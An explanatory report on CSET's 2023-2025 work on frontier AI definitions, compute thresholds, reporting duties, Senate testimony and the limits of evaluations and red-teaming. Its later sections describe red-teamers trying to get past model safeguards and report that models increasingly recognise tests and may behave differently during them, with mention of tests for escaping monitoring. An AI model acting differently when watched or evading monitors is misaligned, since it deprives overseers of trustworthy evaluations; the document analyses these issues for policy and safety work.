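# CSET's work on frontier AI governance, evaluation and incident reporting, 2023 to 2025

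## What CSET is and how it defined frontier AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. Between 2023 and 2025, its researchers published papers on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. They studied how a law could identify such models, what developers should tell the government about them, what tests can reveal, and how to record harm caused by AI. Defining frontier AI comes first because without a definition nobody can tell whom a rule applies to, but agreeing on one has proved difficult.

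### Founding, money and earlier work

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The founding team included a former senior CIA analyst and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, who co-wrote much of CSET's later work on frontier AI, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

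In its grant notice, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It also worried that heavy regulation of AI could come too early, and that CSET might hasten it by drawing attention to the subject. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought the foundation's total to about $102 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that this was enough to fund CSET through 2025. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for most of CSET's early work. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* entry, for example, records $3 million in March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

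Safety was already part of that work. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introductory series from 2021, CSET sorted the technical problems into robustness (whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (whether its human operators can analyze and understand it) and specification (whether its behavior matches what the designer intended). *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrated each problem with invented but plausible disasters. In one, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and a power company's software mistakes it for a glut of electricity and shuts down several plants. In a follow-up scenario, the company has fixed that flaw, but during a heat wave the software runs the turbines until they break because its algorithm does not account for wear.

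Arnold and Toner wanted the government to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), much as US authorities do for aviation. They also asked for money for safety research and testing capacity. A later data brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covered the research literature on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

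CSET still called for reporting and testing from 2023 on, but the kinds of systems and dangers it emphasized changed. The systems in the 2021 scenarios are mostly narrow and fragile: a skin cancer app, a ship's vision system, an autopilot. People die because the software fails at its job. Arnold and Toner acknowledged deliberate misuse but concentrated on accidents. By 2023 the concern had widened to general-purpose models that might be dangerous because they work well, for instance by giving competent help to someone building a biological weapon.

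### A forecast from 2023, and the ties to industry

This newer concern shaped *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, a report on a virtual roundtable that CSET and Google DeepMind hosted in July 2023. In it CSET listed five ways in which developers were extending language models:

- multimodality, or handling images and sound as well as text
- tool use
- deeper reasoning and planning
- larger and more capable memory
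- more interaction between AI systems

Participants broadly expected more capable systems within a few years, and CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* warned that these extensions could make the risks significantly larger. All five are now ordinary features of leading models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes faster progress on three of four capability measures to reasoning models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI agents that act on the company's own systems and help build their successors. The forecast was fairly safe, since developers were already working on all five.

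DeepMind had organized the roundtable series that included this event, and other companies were also involved in CSET's frontier work. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2021 to November 2023, when she left during the upheaval over the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors to CSET's workshops in the summer of 2023. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that the three-part scheme in *AI Accidents* came from DeepMind's safety team.

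CSET disclosed these ties, and Toner's board seat was unpaid. It is hard to say how the ties would have influenced the work. The definition of frontier AI that Toner came to favor would put new duties on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and few others, which would hardly benefit them. But the duties she thought ready for use were light, and a company that expects regulation may well prefer to start with those. There was also a practical reason to involve the companies, since they employed most of the people who knew how to build these models. CSET itself listed this concentration of expertise as an obstacle to government oversight.

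### Two meanings of "frontier"

CSET ran the summer workshops with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Toner and Timothy Fist, a fellow there, then published their own conclusions in a blog post. They pointed out that people use "frontier AI" for two different categories.

A cutting-edge definition of frontier AI covers models that push the limits of what AI can do, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. It can be narrow, covering only models of unprecedented capability or scale, or broader, including some that are slightly behind. A risk-based definition covers any model above a certain level of riskiness, whatever its age. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had used a definition of this kind earlier in 2023, in what was then the main paper proposing frontier regulation. Theirs covered highly capable foundation models (large models that developers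 adapt to many uses) if there was good reason to suspect they had capabilities that could severely threaten public safety.

Toner and Fist judged the cutting-edge definition more feasible than the risk definition, although the latter is appealing because severe risk is the reason to regulate these models. One reason is that if dangerous models never leave the category, "frontier" will eventually include systems far behind the state of the art, which doesn't fit the meaning of the word. The weightier reason is that nobody knew what the next general-purpose models would be able to do, and they wanted rules that would help the government find out. A regulator can apply the cutting-edge definition just by comparing models with one another, whereas the risk definition requires it to know already which models are dangerous, and in 2023 there was no agreed set of tests for that.

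The drawback of this definition is that a dangerous model stops counting as frontier once enough better models appear. This matters a great deal for rules about safeguards or protecting models from theft, because a model that can help with a weapon keeps that ability when its successor comes out, and may become more capable if someone later connects it to better tools. It matters less for reporting rules, because the developer will have reported on the model while it was new. Toner and Fist accepted that governments probably have to manage both kinds of risk, but doubted that a single regulatory structure could do it.

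### The case for counting compute, and two objections

Unlike either definition, a compute threshold gives an official a quick way to decide whether a particular model counts. The threshold is a rule that applies to every model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is above a set number.

Toner and Fist saw several advantages in a threshold based on training compute. For a given type of model, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so new abilities are likely to appear first in the models that use the most. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would automatically exempt small developers. Since compute comes from physical chips in data centers, a threshold could also complement rules on that hardware.

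They objected to relying on compute alone because new methods might use compute differently or need less of it, and because strict duties above a compute threshold would give developers a reason to use creative accounting. They compared this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many people split large sums into smaller ones to avoid notice. An AI developer might, for example, train a model in two stages of 6×10²⁵ operations each and treat the results as two models, although the finished system used 1.2×10²⁶ operations in total.

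The banking comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid reporting, and the reporting rule survives. A regulator could likewise require developers to add up the compute from every stage of training, and it would have to watch a handful of companies instead of millions of bank customers. The incentive to evade the threshold also depends on what the rule requires of companies above it, and few would redesign their training to avoid filling out a short form. Training methods that need less compute are a more serious problem, because a developer who finds one falls below the threshold without trying to evade it.

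Workshop participants suggested criteria to use alongside compute: scores on benchmarks or on tests for dangerous capabilities, the money or energy spent on development, and how far a model has become part of daily life. A law could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to cover additional models. Or it could start by covering a broad set of models and let companies earn exemptions, in the way that US copyright law shields online platforms that take down infringing material on request. Toner and Fist wrote that the regulator would need the power to update the criteria regularly under either design.

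### Three test cases

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use 10²⁶ as a reference point when they debate thresholds.

Three cases show how much the results differ between the number and the two definitions. The third is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

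| Model | Cutting-edge definition | Risk definition | More than 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose model that sets capability records, 5×10²⁵ operations | Frontier | Frontier if there is good reason to suspect severe danger | No |
| Two-year-old general-purpose model, 2×10²⁶ operations | Frontier only if the line is drawn thickly | Frontier if it is dangerous, whatever its age | Yes |
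| AlphaFold | Unclear: it broke new ground, but in one narrow field | A dangerous successor would count, unless the definition covers only foundation models | No |

The cutting-edge definition is meant to cover the record-setting model, but that model used half the compute needed to reach the threshold. The two-year-old model used four times as much compute and stays above the threshold however many better models appear. A fixed threshold chosen to approximate the cutting edge therefore covers more and more old models over time. Toner and Fist disliked the same feature in the risk definition, and a fixed threshold includes old models even without evidence that they are dangerous.

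AlphaFold pushed the limits of what AI could do, and only the restriction to general-purpose models excludes it from the definition of frontier AI. Toner and Fist left open how to handle narrow models whose advanced forms could pose serious risks. The executive order's lower threshold for biological data was one answer, but that approach works only if someone has identified the dangerous field in advance.

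### The 10²⁶ line in 2026

Models below the threshold have now set performance records. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published data on how it trains its Claude models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. The totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter, so omitted stages do not explain the low totals.

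The objection about methods that need less compute was therefore borne out in only about three years. A 10²⁶ rule would miss most of a leading developer's releases for the year, including some that count as frontier under any reading of the cutting-edge definition. It might still cover the strongest models. One reply to backslashN pointed out that the statement was about most Claude models, so the top ones could have used more compute.

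Lowering the line brings a different difficulty. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill that classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier and that he attributed to Anthropic. He argued that it would eventually take in much of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) records. He later put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed line, and said that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). ("FLOPs" are floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute.)

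Kaplan's data weaken the first part of that complaint, since the gap is less than tenfold for many recent Claude models. The worry about small firms is harder to dismiss. A high threshold spared them in 2023 because that much compute was expensive, but a fixed amount of compute gets cheaper as chips improve. A regulator who can adjust only the threshold can't account for both better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, and cheaper chips, which are a reason to raise it.

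Some in the industry have looked for a better single measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, together with other measurements. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. This is close to the mix of criteria that the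 workshop participants discussed in 2023, and it makes the definition of frontier AI depend on how good the tests are.

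## The case for telling the government first, and Toner's Senate testimony

Toner and Fist favored the cutting-edge definition partly because it suited the rule they wanted first, one requiring developers to tell the government what they were building. Over the following year, a CSET colleague and then Toner urged Congress to adopt this idea and added to it.

### A registry before licenses

The design came from a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which had proposed a registry of large models. Toner and Fist compared it to the registration of companies. A corporation has to register with a state before doing business there, and in the same way nobody could legally use, sell or buy a frontier model unless its developer had registered it. For each planned or finished model, the developer would give the regulator:

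- the amount of training compute
- key facts about the training data and the model's architecture, such as its number of parameters
- its results on benchmarks and on tests for dangerous capabilities
- the developer's risk management and security practices

The regulator would decide how much of this to publish, since some of it could help competitors or hackers.

A license differs from a registration because the regulator can refuse it. To refuse for good reasons, officials have to know which risks are unacceptable and how to detect them. Toner and Fist doubted that anyone knew this well enough in 2023. Developers had no mature practices for managing the risks, and agencies had too few people who understood frontier AI. Burdensome requirements might also lead companies to design systems that fell outside the rules.

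There was no agreed set of tests to make mandatory, so Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report whatever tests they were running, and that the regulator turn these into requirements over time. They thought rules against model theft were closest to ready, because the software industry already had suitable security standards.

They also hoped that running a registry would build up the regulator, and called such a body a "seed crystal" for greater capacity. That may be optimistic. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, told a Senate homeland security subcommittee on September 19, 2023, that new agencies can go wrong when Congress gives them more money than they can spend well, or when it gives them a little and then forgets about them.

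Murdick, too, wanted the government to start by gathering information, according to *Advanced Technology* (2023), the record of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing. But he was concerned mainly with harm that AI was already doing, and thought there was still some time to prepare for superintelligent systems. He asked for incident reports, stronger auditing and a catalog of the powers that existing agencies could use. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, who testified beside him, wanted much more. He proposed independent assessments of frontier models before training, during training and before release, and wanted the government to be able to hold back any that were not safe enough.

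### Woodside's warning about the executive order

President Biden's executive order required reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The reports had to include the results of safety tests, but the order did not create a registry.

*Keeping Up with the Frontier*, a 2024 CSET article by junior fellow Thomas Woodside, called for Congress to write this duty into law. Woodside considered it a sensible hedge while experts disagreed about the danger. If severe risks appear, the government will have had a warning, and if they never do, a few rich companies will have reported on tests they were probably running anyway. He thought the government should also know if a company was not testing its models.

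Woodside's main worry was the order's legal basis. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for mobilizing the defense industry, and it was unclear whether companies had to run safety tests or only report the ones they chose to run. A later president could also rescind the whole order. A statute would be harder to undo, and Congress could use it to settle whether companies had to run the tests and to set up an office to read the reports.

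He added that early warning helps little if the government cannot respond. Congress could, for example, require a developer to offer a model with advanced hacking skills first to the people who defend critical infrastructure, or give officials temporary power to halt a dangerous model. Such powers would fill a gap in the registry proposal, but they bring back the difficulty that led Toner and Fist to begin with reporting, because officials would need evidence good enough to justify a halt. A mistaken halt would also cost a company far more than an unnecessary report, so the hedge would no longer be cheap.

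### Toner's argument to the Senate

Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024, ten months after she left OpenAI's board. She said that the views were her own and did not represent any organization, so CSET did not formally stand behind them. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, reasoned as follows:

1. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seriously intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is roughly as smart as a human. Many of their staff thought this achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.
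2. Many of the same people believe that the result could be disastrous, either because someone misuses the technology or because nobody can control it.
3. Nobody has scientifically grounded, agreed methods for measuring how capable or dangerous a model is. Methods for managing the danger are just as immature, and Toner expected current ones to fail as systems get smarter.
4. Companies compete for investors, customers and researchers, which pushes them to release models quickly. In some of them the launch date determines how much safety work gets done.
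5. Waiting is therefore a risky choice too, since companies will go on building and releasing these systems before the science matures.

Her evidence for these steps varies in strength. The companies' own statements confirm their aims, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders were still writing about approaching superintelligence in December 2026. For the second step she quoted four famous figures, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The quotations show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

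When the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked for examples of commercial pressure, Toner drew on her time at OpenAI (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She said that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, she said, OpenAI brought out a voice assistant the day before a Google event that threatened to upstage it, and people inside the company worried that it had not fully kept its safety commitments.

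William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same pattern, saying that managers promised customers a date and then worked out how much safety testing would fit. He also said that for long periods, security holes would have let hundreds of employees steal the company's most advanced models. These accounts support each other, but they are mostly about one company, and nobody from OpenAI or Microsoft was on the panel to answer them.

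Toner then proposed six measures:

- Require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
- Pay for research on how to measure AI and make it safe.
- Build up independent auditing by requiring audits of some systems and having a federal authority license the auditors.
- Protect employees who raise safety concerns.
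- Bring more technical experts into government, partly by simplifying hiring.
- Clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

Toner asked Congress to put the reporting duty into law as a step toward disclosure, linking to Woodside's article and to a rule the Commerce Department had proposed six days earlier. Most of the other measures would make disclosures easier to check or use. An auditor can verify confidential information without publishing it, and an employee can reveal what a company left out. Protecting such employees matters all the more because, as Toner told Blumenthal, existing whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking, and few laws governed AI development. Saunders said OpenAI had threatened to take departing employees' equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

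Liability would give companies a financial reason to take care. Senator John Kennedy asked why existing tort and contract law was not enough. Toner replied that it was very unclear which of the companies involved in building and selling an AI product should be responsible for unintended harm, and that the law had not dealt well with similar problems in software security.

Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced. She pointed to "if-then commitments", which require a developer to add specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. She praised the framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley were drafting, which included licensing, but her own six measures did not include licensing developers. Another witness, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, endorsed licensing outright and compared it to the licenses that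 doctors and lawyers need.

### Objections and replies

Companies often told Congress that the science was too young for regulation. Toner replied that they were admitting they couldn't tell whether their systems were safe while asking to be trusted with them anyway. Her reply is a good argument against having no rules at all, but it does not show that any particular rule is ready. In 2023 she had herself argued for postponing licensing and mandatory tests because the field was immature. The two positions are consistent as long as the first rules are ones that officials can apply without much science, and reporting is the clearest example.

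Hawley raised the argument that regulation would let China win. Toner answered that China was regulating its own AI sector fairly heavily and scrambling to keep up, with a weak economy and limited access to advanced chips. She also argued that rules can encourage innovation. When banks had to bear the cost of credit card fraud, they invented better security. AI developers may not respond the same way, because a bank can count its fraud losses, but nobody can count the losses from a disaster that never happened. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told the senators that people who work on safety struggle to get promoted for this reason.

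Saunders thought a foreign government might steal the best American models, in which case careful security would protect the US lead. Toner's case for reporting hardly depends on any of this, though. Filing reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so competition with China is mainly an argument against heavier requirements.

The witnesses disagreed more about timelines. Saunders estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare, and told Hawley that whether OpenAI was doing enough depended on how fast its research progressed. Harris thought the date hardly mattered, because he and researchers who feared human extinction wanted nearly the same laws. Mitchell questioned the idea of human-level machine intelligence. She did not know what it would mean and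 preferred systems built for specific tasks, which people can test more rigorously.

Woodside's hedge deals with uncertainty about dates fairly well, since a duty that imposes little burden is worth having even if the danger is unlikely. It is a weaker answer to Mitchell, because if nobody can say what AGI is, the government cannot learn from a report how close a company has come to it. Officials would have to ask about specific abilities, such as finding software flaws. Toner likewise advised them in her written testimony not to wait for a perfect definition.

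Another difficulty, which follows from Toner's own account of the science, is that reports of test results will not be worth much if the tests are poor. She wanted research money for better tests, and in the meantime officials can at least learn from a report what a company has and hasn't tried. But a company can describe its tests truthfully and still reveal little. Hawley read out Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI conducted extensive testing and brought in outside experts before every release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said that one could accurately describe the company's work that way. The important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team had been involved from the start or only a couple of weeks before launch. A useful reporting form would have to cover those details, and auditors would have to check the answers.

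### What other proposals take for granted

CSET later looked at how widely other groups shared such assumptions. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five proposals:

- OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach to frontier risk
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups
- the 2023 paper on frontier regulation by Anderljung and colleagues
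- SB-1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for failing to guard against catastrophic harm
- a 2024 framework from four US senators, focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and similar dangers

For each plan, they asked which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, who has to carry out the tasks and whether they are able to, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the aim. They used the answers to identify the assumptions each plan depends on. The table lists some of the most widely shared assumptions and adds whether a reporting duty depends on them.

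| Assumption | Proposals sharing it | Does a reporting duty need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures by developers are useful | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 of 5 | Yes, at least between developers and government |
| Safety and risk management standards are necessary | 5 of 5 | No, though reports are harder to compare without them |
| Government has the talent for technical tasks | 4 of 5 | Yes, to understand the reports |
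| Capable outside auditors exist and have access | 4 of 5 | Not to collect reports, but Toner's plan needs them to check the contents |
| It is effective to track risks before they cause harm | 4 of 5 | Yes, if the reports are to give early warning |

Reporting therefore rests on fewer assumptions than most of the alternatives. It does not require agreement on which safeguards work, and there was little such agreement among the five proposals. But the unanimous support for disclosure is weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI's document did not specifically mention disclosing information to the government. Narayanan and colleagues counted it because the company planned to publish documentation on its models and warn other developers about flaws. The five proposals were also chosen by hand, so they cannot represent everyone with a stake in the matter.

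The most doubtful assumption behind reporting is that the government has the necessary expertise. At Toner's hearing, Senator Dick Durbin wondered how officials could regulate an industry they did not understand. Mitchell pointed out that technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Toner thought pay was only part of the problem, because she knew people who wanted government jobs and could not get through the hiring process. Toner and Fist had expected a registry to help create this expertise, so the government would not need all of it at the start, but someone would still have to be able to understand the first reports.

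### What became of the reporting duty

The Commerce Department's proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made reporting under the executive order routine. Developers would have filed quarterly reports and answered follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirement for AI Model Developers*, the reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the compute thresholds in Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and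 Security on Proposed Rule* (2024).

Woodside's warning came true about a year later. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the rule, which was still only a proposal.

States then went further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047 less than two weeks after Toner's hearing, but a year later he signed SB-53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

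At the federal level, AI companies have only promised outside audits. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Toner had wanted Congress to require some audits, and she had wanted a federal authority to license the auditors.

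Congress has debated AI legislation at length but passed little of it. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have required audits, incident reports and published documentation on models, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill two years after Toner's hearing.

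By December 2026 there were three main proposals for frontier AI, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues note. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, a power well beyond keeping a registry. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, control over releases has come before any law requiring regular reports, whereas Toner and Fist wanted reporting first. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent organizations to evaluate models, although CSET's 2025 report described serious obstacles to building a strong auditing industry.

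The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, so its success would depend on whether the government could hire them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

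## What evaluations and red-teaming can show, and who should run them

The three main proposals in Congress all depend on someone testing frontier models and reading the results correctly. CSET published several guides to this kind of testing between 2023 and 2025, and much of their advice is about how easily people misread the results.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and elicitation

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is one kind of evaluation, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Capability elicitation means testing what a system can do, ideally with the best prompts and tools available.

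Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A red team would try to get it to answer anyway, while someone eliciting capabilities would want to know whether the explanation was correct. The two overlap because testers may have to break the safeguards to see the capability, and CSET noted in a 2025 post that people often use the terms red-teaming and capability elicitation interchangeably.

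The term "red team" became popular through Cold War military simulations, where it meant the side that played the enemy. Cybersecurity specialists later adopted it for staged attacks on buildings and computer networks. In an October 2023 post for CSET, research analyst Jessica Ji asked what the term meant in AI. Two months earlier, the White House had co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They typed prompts to try to make the models produce errors or unsafe outputs, such as a wrong answer to a math problem or a fake credit card number the model was supposed to keep secret.

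Ji pointed out that some experts saw testing by prompt as closer to stress-testing software than to simulating an attack. A real attacker might steal the model, corrupt its training data or extract private data through a connected app. Testing by prompt also leaves out the many AI systems that don't take prompts. She warned that if regulators required red-teaming without defining it, the requirement would be open to many interpretations.

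### What each kind of test measures

A 2025 explainer from CSET divides safety evaluations into two groups. Model evaluations test whether a model is capable of something, based only on its outputs. Contextual evaluations assess the model's effect on people or other systems, such as whether it would be useful to a criminal. In the table, capability tests and benchmarks are model evaluations, and the other two are contextual.

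| Type | What testers do | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Ask the model to do something risky, such as describe a virology protocol | Whether it can produce the output | Whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and whether it would help anyone do harm |
| Benchmark | Grade the model's answers to a fixed set of questions | How models compare with one another and over time | Whether the model understands the subject or its developer trained it for the test |
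| Red-teaming | Try to get past the safeguards | Whether these testers can find a weakness | Weaknesses they did not look for or lacked the skill to find |
| Uplift study | Compare people doing a task with and without the model | How much the model helps them | Whether a good plan on paper would work in practice |

All of these tests are proxies, because evaluators will not carry out a biological attack to test whether a chatbot helps. Contextual tests come closer to measuring that help, but their results depend heavily on who takes part. The RAND Corporation, for example, set aside up to 3,600 hours for teams to plan a biological attack, some of them with a language model. An earlier CSET explainer reported that the models of the time were not significantly more useful than the internet. The participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a model was. The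 study dates from January 2024, so it provides little evidence about current models.

The earlier explainer also warned that future models might recognize a test and behave differently during it. Developers might even encourage this if regulation depended on the results, much as Volkswagen designed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. By 2026 models increasingly recognized tests, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November.

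### Why a clean result proves so little

In December 2024 CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. CSET's post about the workshop groups the difficulties with red-teaming under measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. Measurement is the most basic. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, because the testers can show the prompt that exposed it, but it can't prove that none exist. People nevertheless hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterward.

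Even a large test that finds no failures leaves uncertainty about how often a chatbot fails. In an invented example, testers draw 300 prompts at random from the requests a chatbot normally receives, and none produces a harmful answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that, a chatbot with a million requests a day could still fail thousands of times a day.

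More importantly, the 1% figure applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, 300 random trials have only about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a prompt, or reads about it online, can use it repeatedly.

A red team searches for weaknesses much as an attacker would, so it is more likely to find that prompt. But its prompts are not a random sample, so the calculation no longer applies. If the team finds nothing, that shows only that people with its skills, time and tools did not get through. That result is still useful when the likely attackers are less skilled or less patient than the testers.

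A test that finds no dangerous help is also ambiguous, since the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been unable to give such help. The workshop post suggests that tests of safeguards could always include a version of the model without them. If that version gives no dangerous help either, the exercise hasn't really tested the safeguards. If it does, the safeguards are keeping the model from being dangerous, and the developer has to worry about someone stealing the model or removing its safeguards.

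CSET also proposed comparing the prompts needed to defeat the safeguards on different versions of a model. Testers could use edit distance, which measures how much one sequence of characters or words differs from another. That would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't measure how hard an attack is, because a long prompt is as easy to copy as a short one once somebody has published it.

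Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further than CSET in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. They add that evaluations cannot reliably forecast future models' abilities or robustly assess risks from autonomous systems, and that current methods cannot overcome these limits. They conclude that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way of making AI safe.

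CSET mostly described problems that better practice could reduce, but Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities is hard to rebut. This limit matters for the if-then commitments that Toner praised to the Senate, because a reassuring test result is a much weaker reason to leave out safeguards than a dangerous result is to add them. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can assess some risks of misuse if the evaluators put in enough effort.

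### Scope, transparency and incentives

Most red-teaming exercises test a model on its own, although many of the harms people fear depend on the setting in which it is used. How much a model helps a hacker, for example, depends partly on the network under attack, which these tests leave out. The explainer's label of "contextual" therefore overstates how much context much red-teaming considers. The results also go out of date when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

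CSET proposed testing whole systems, repeating the tests regularly and releasing models to small groups first, as software companies do with beta versions. Testers could also start from a short list of what a model is allowed to do, instead of listing everything it must not do. Some problems will still appear only after release, and finding those depends on incident reports.

Workshop participants from every background wanted more transparency. Companies have understandable reasons to withhold details, but without those details outsiders can't tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined 228 accounts of red-teaming and found that some researchers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

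CSET wanted companies to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise. It also wanted a standards body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to collect and publish best practices. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* (2026), asked 17 practitioners what such disclosures should contain. The practitioners agreed on four essentials:

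- the threat model, meaning a description of the system, who might misuse it or be harmed by it, and how
- details of the method
- the harms that testers managed to produce
- information that helps someone fix the problems

The list is a reasonable start on the reporting form that Toner's hearing showed was needed. But it doesn't include who decided that the testing was enough, and seventeen people can't set a standard for the industry.

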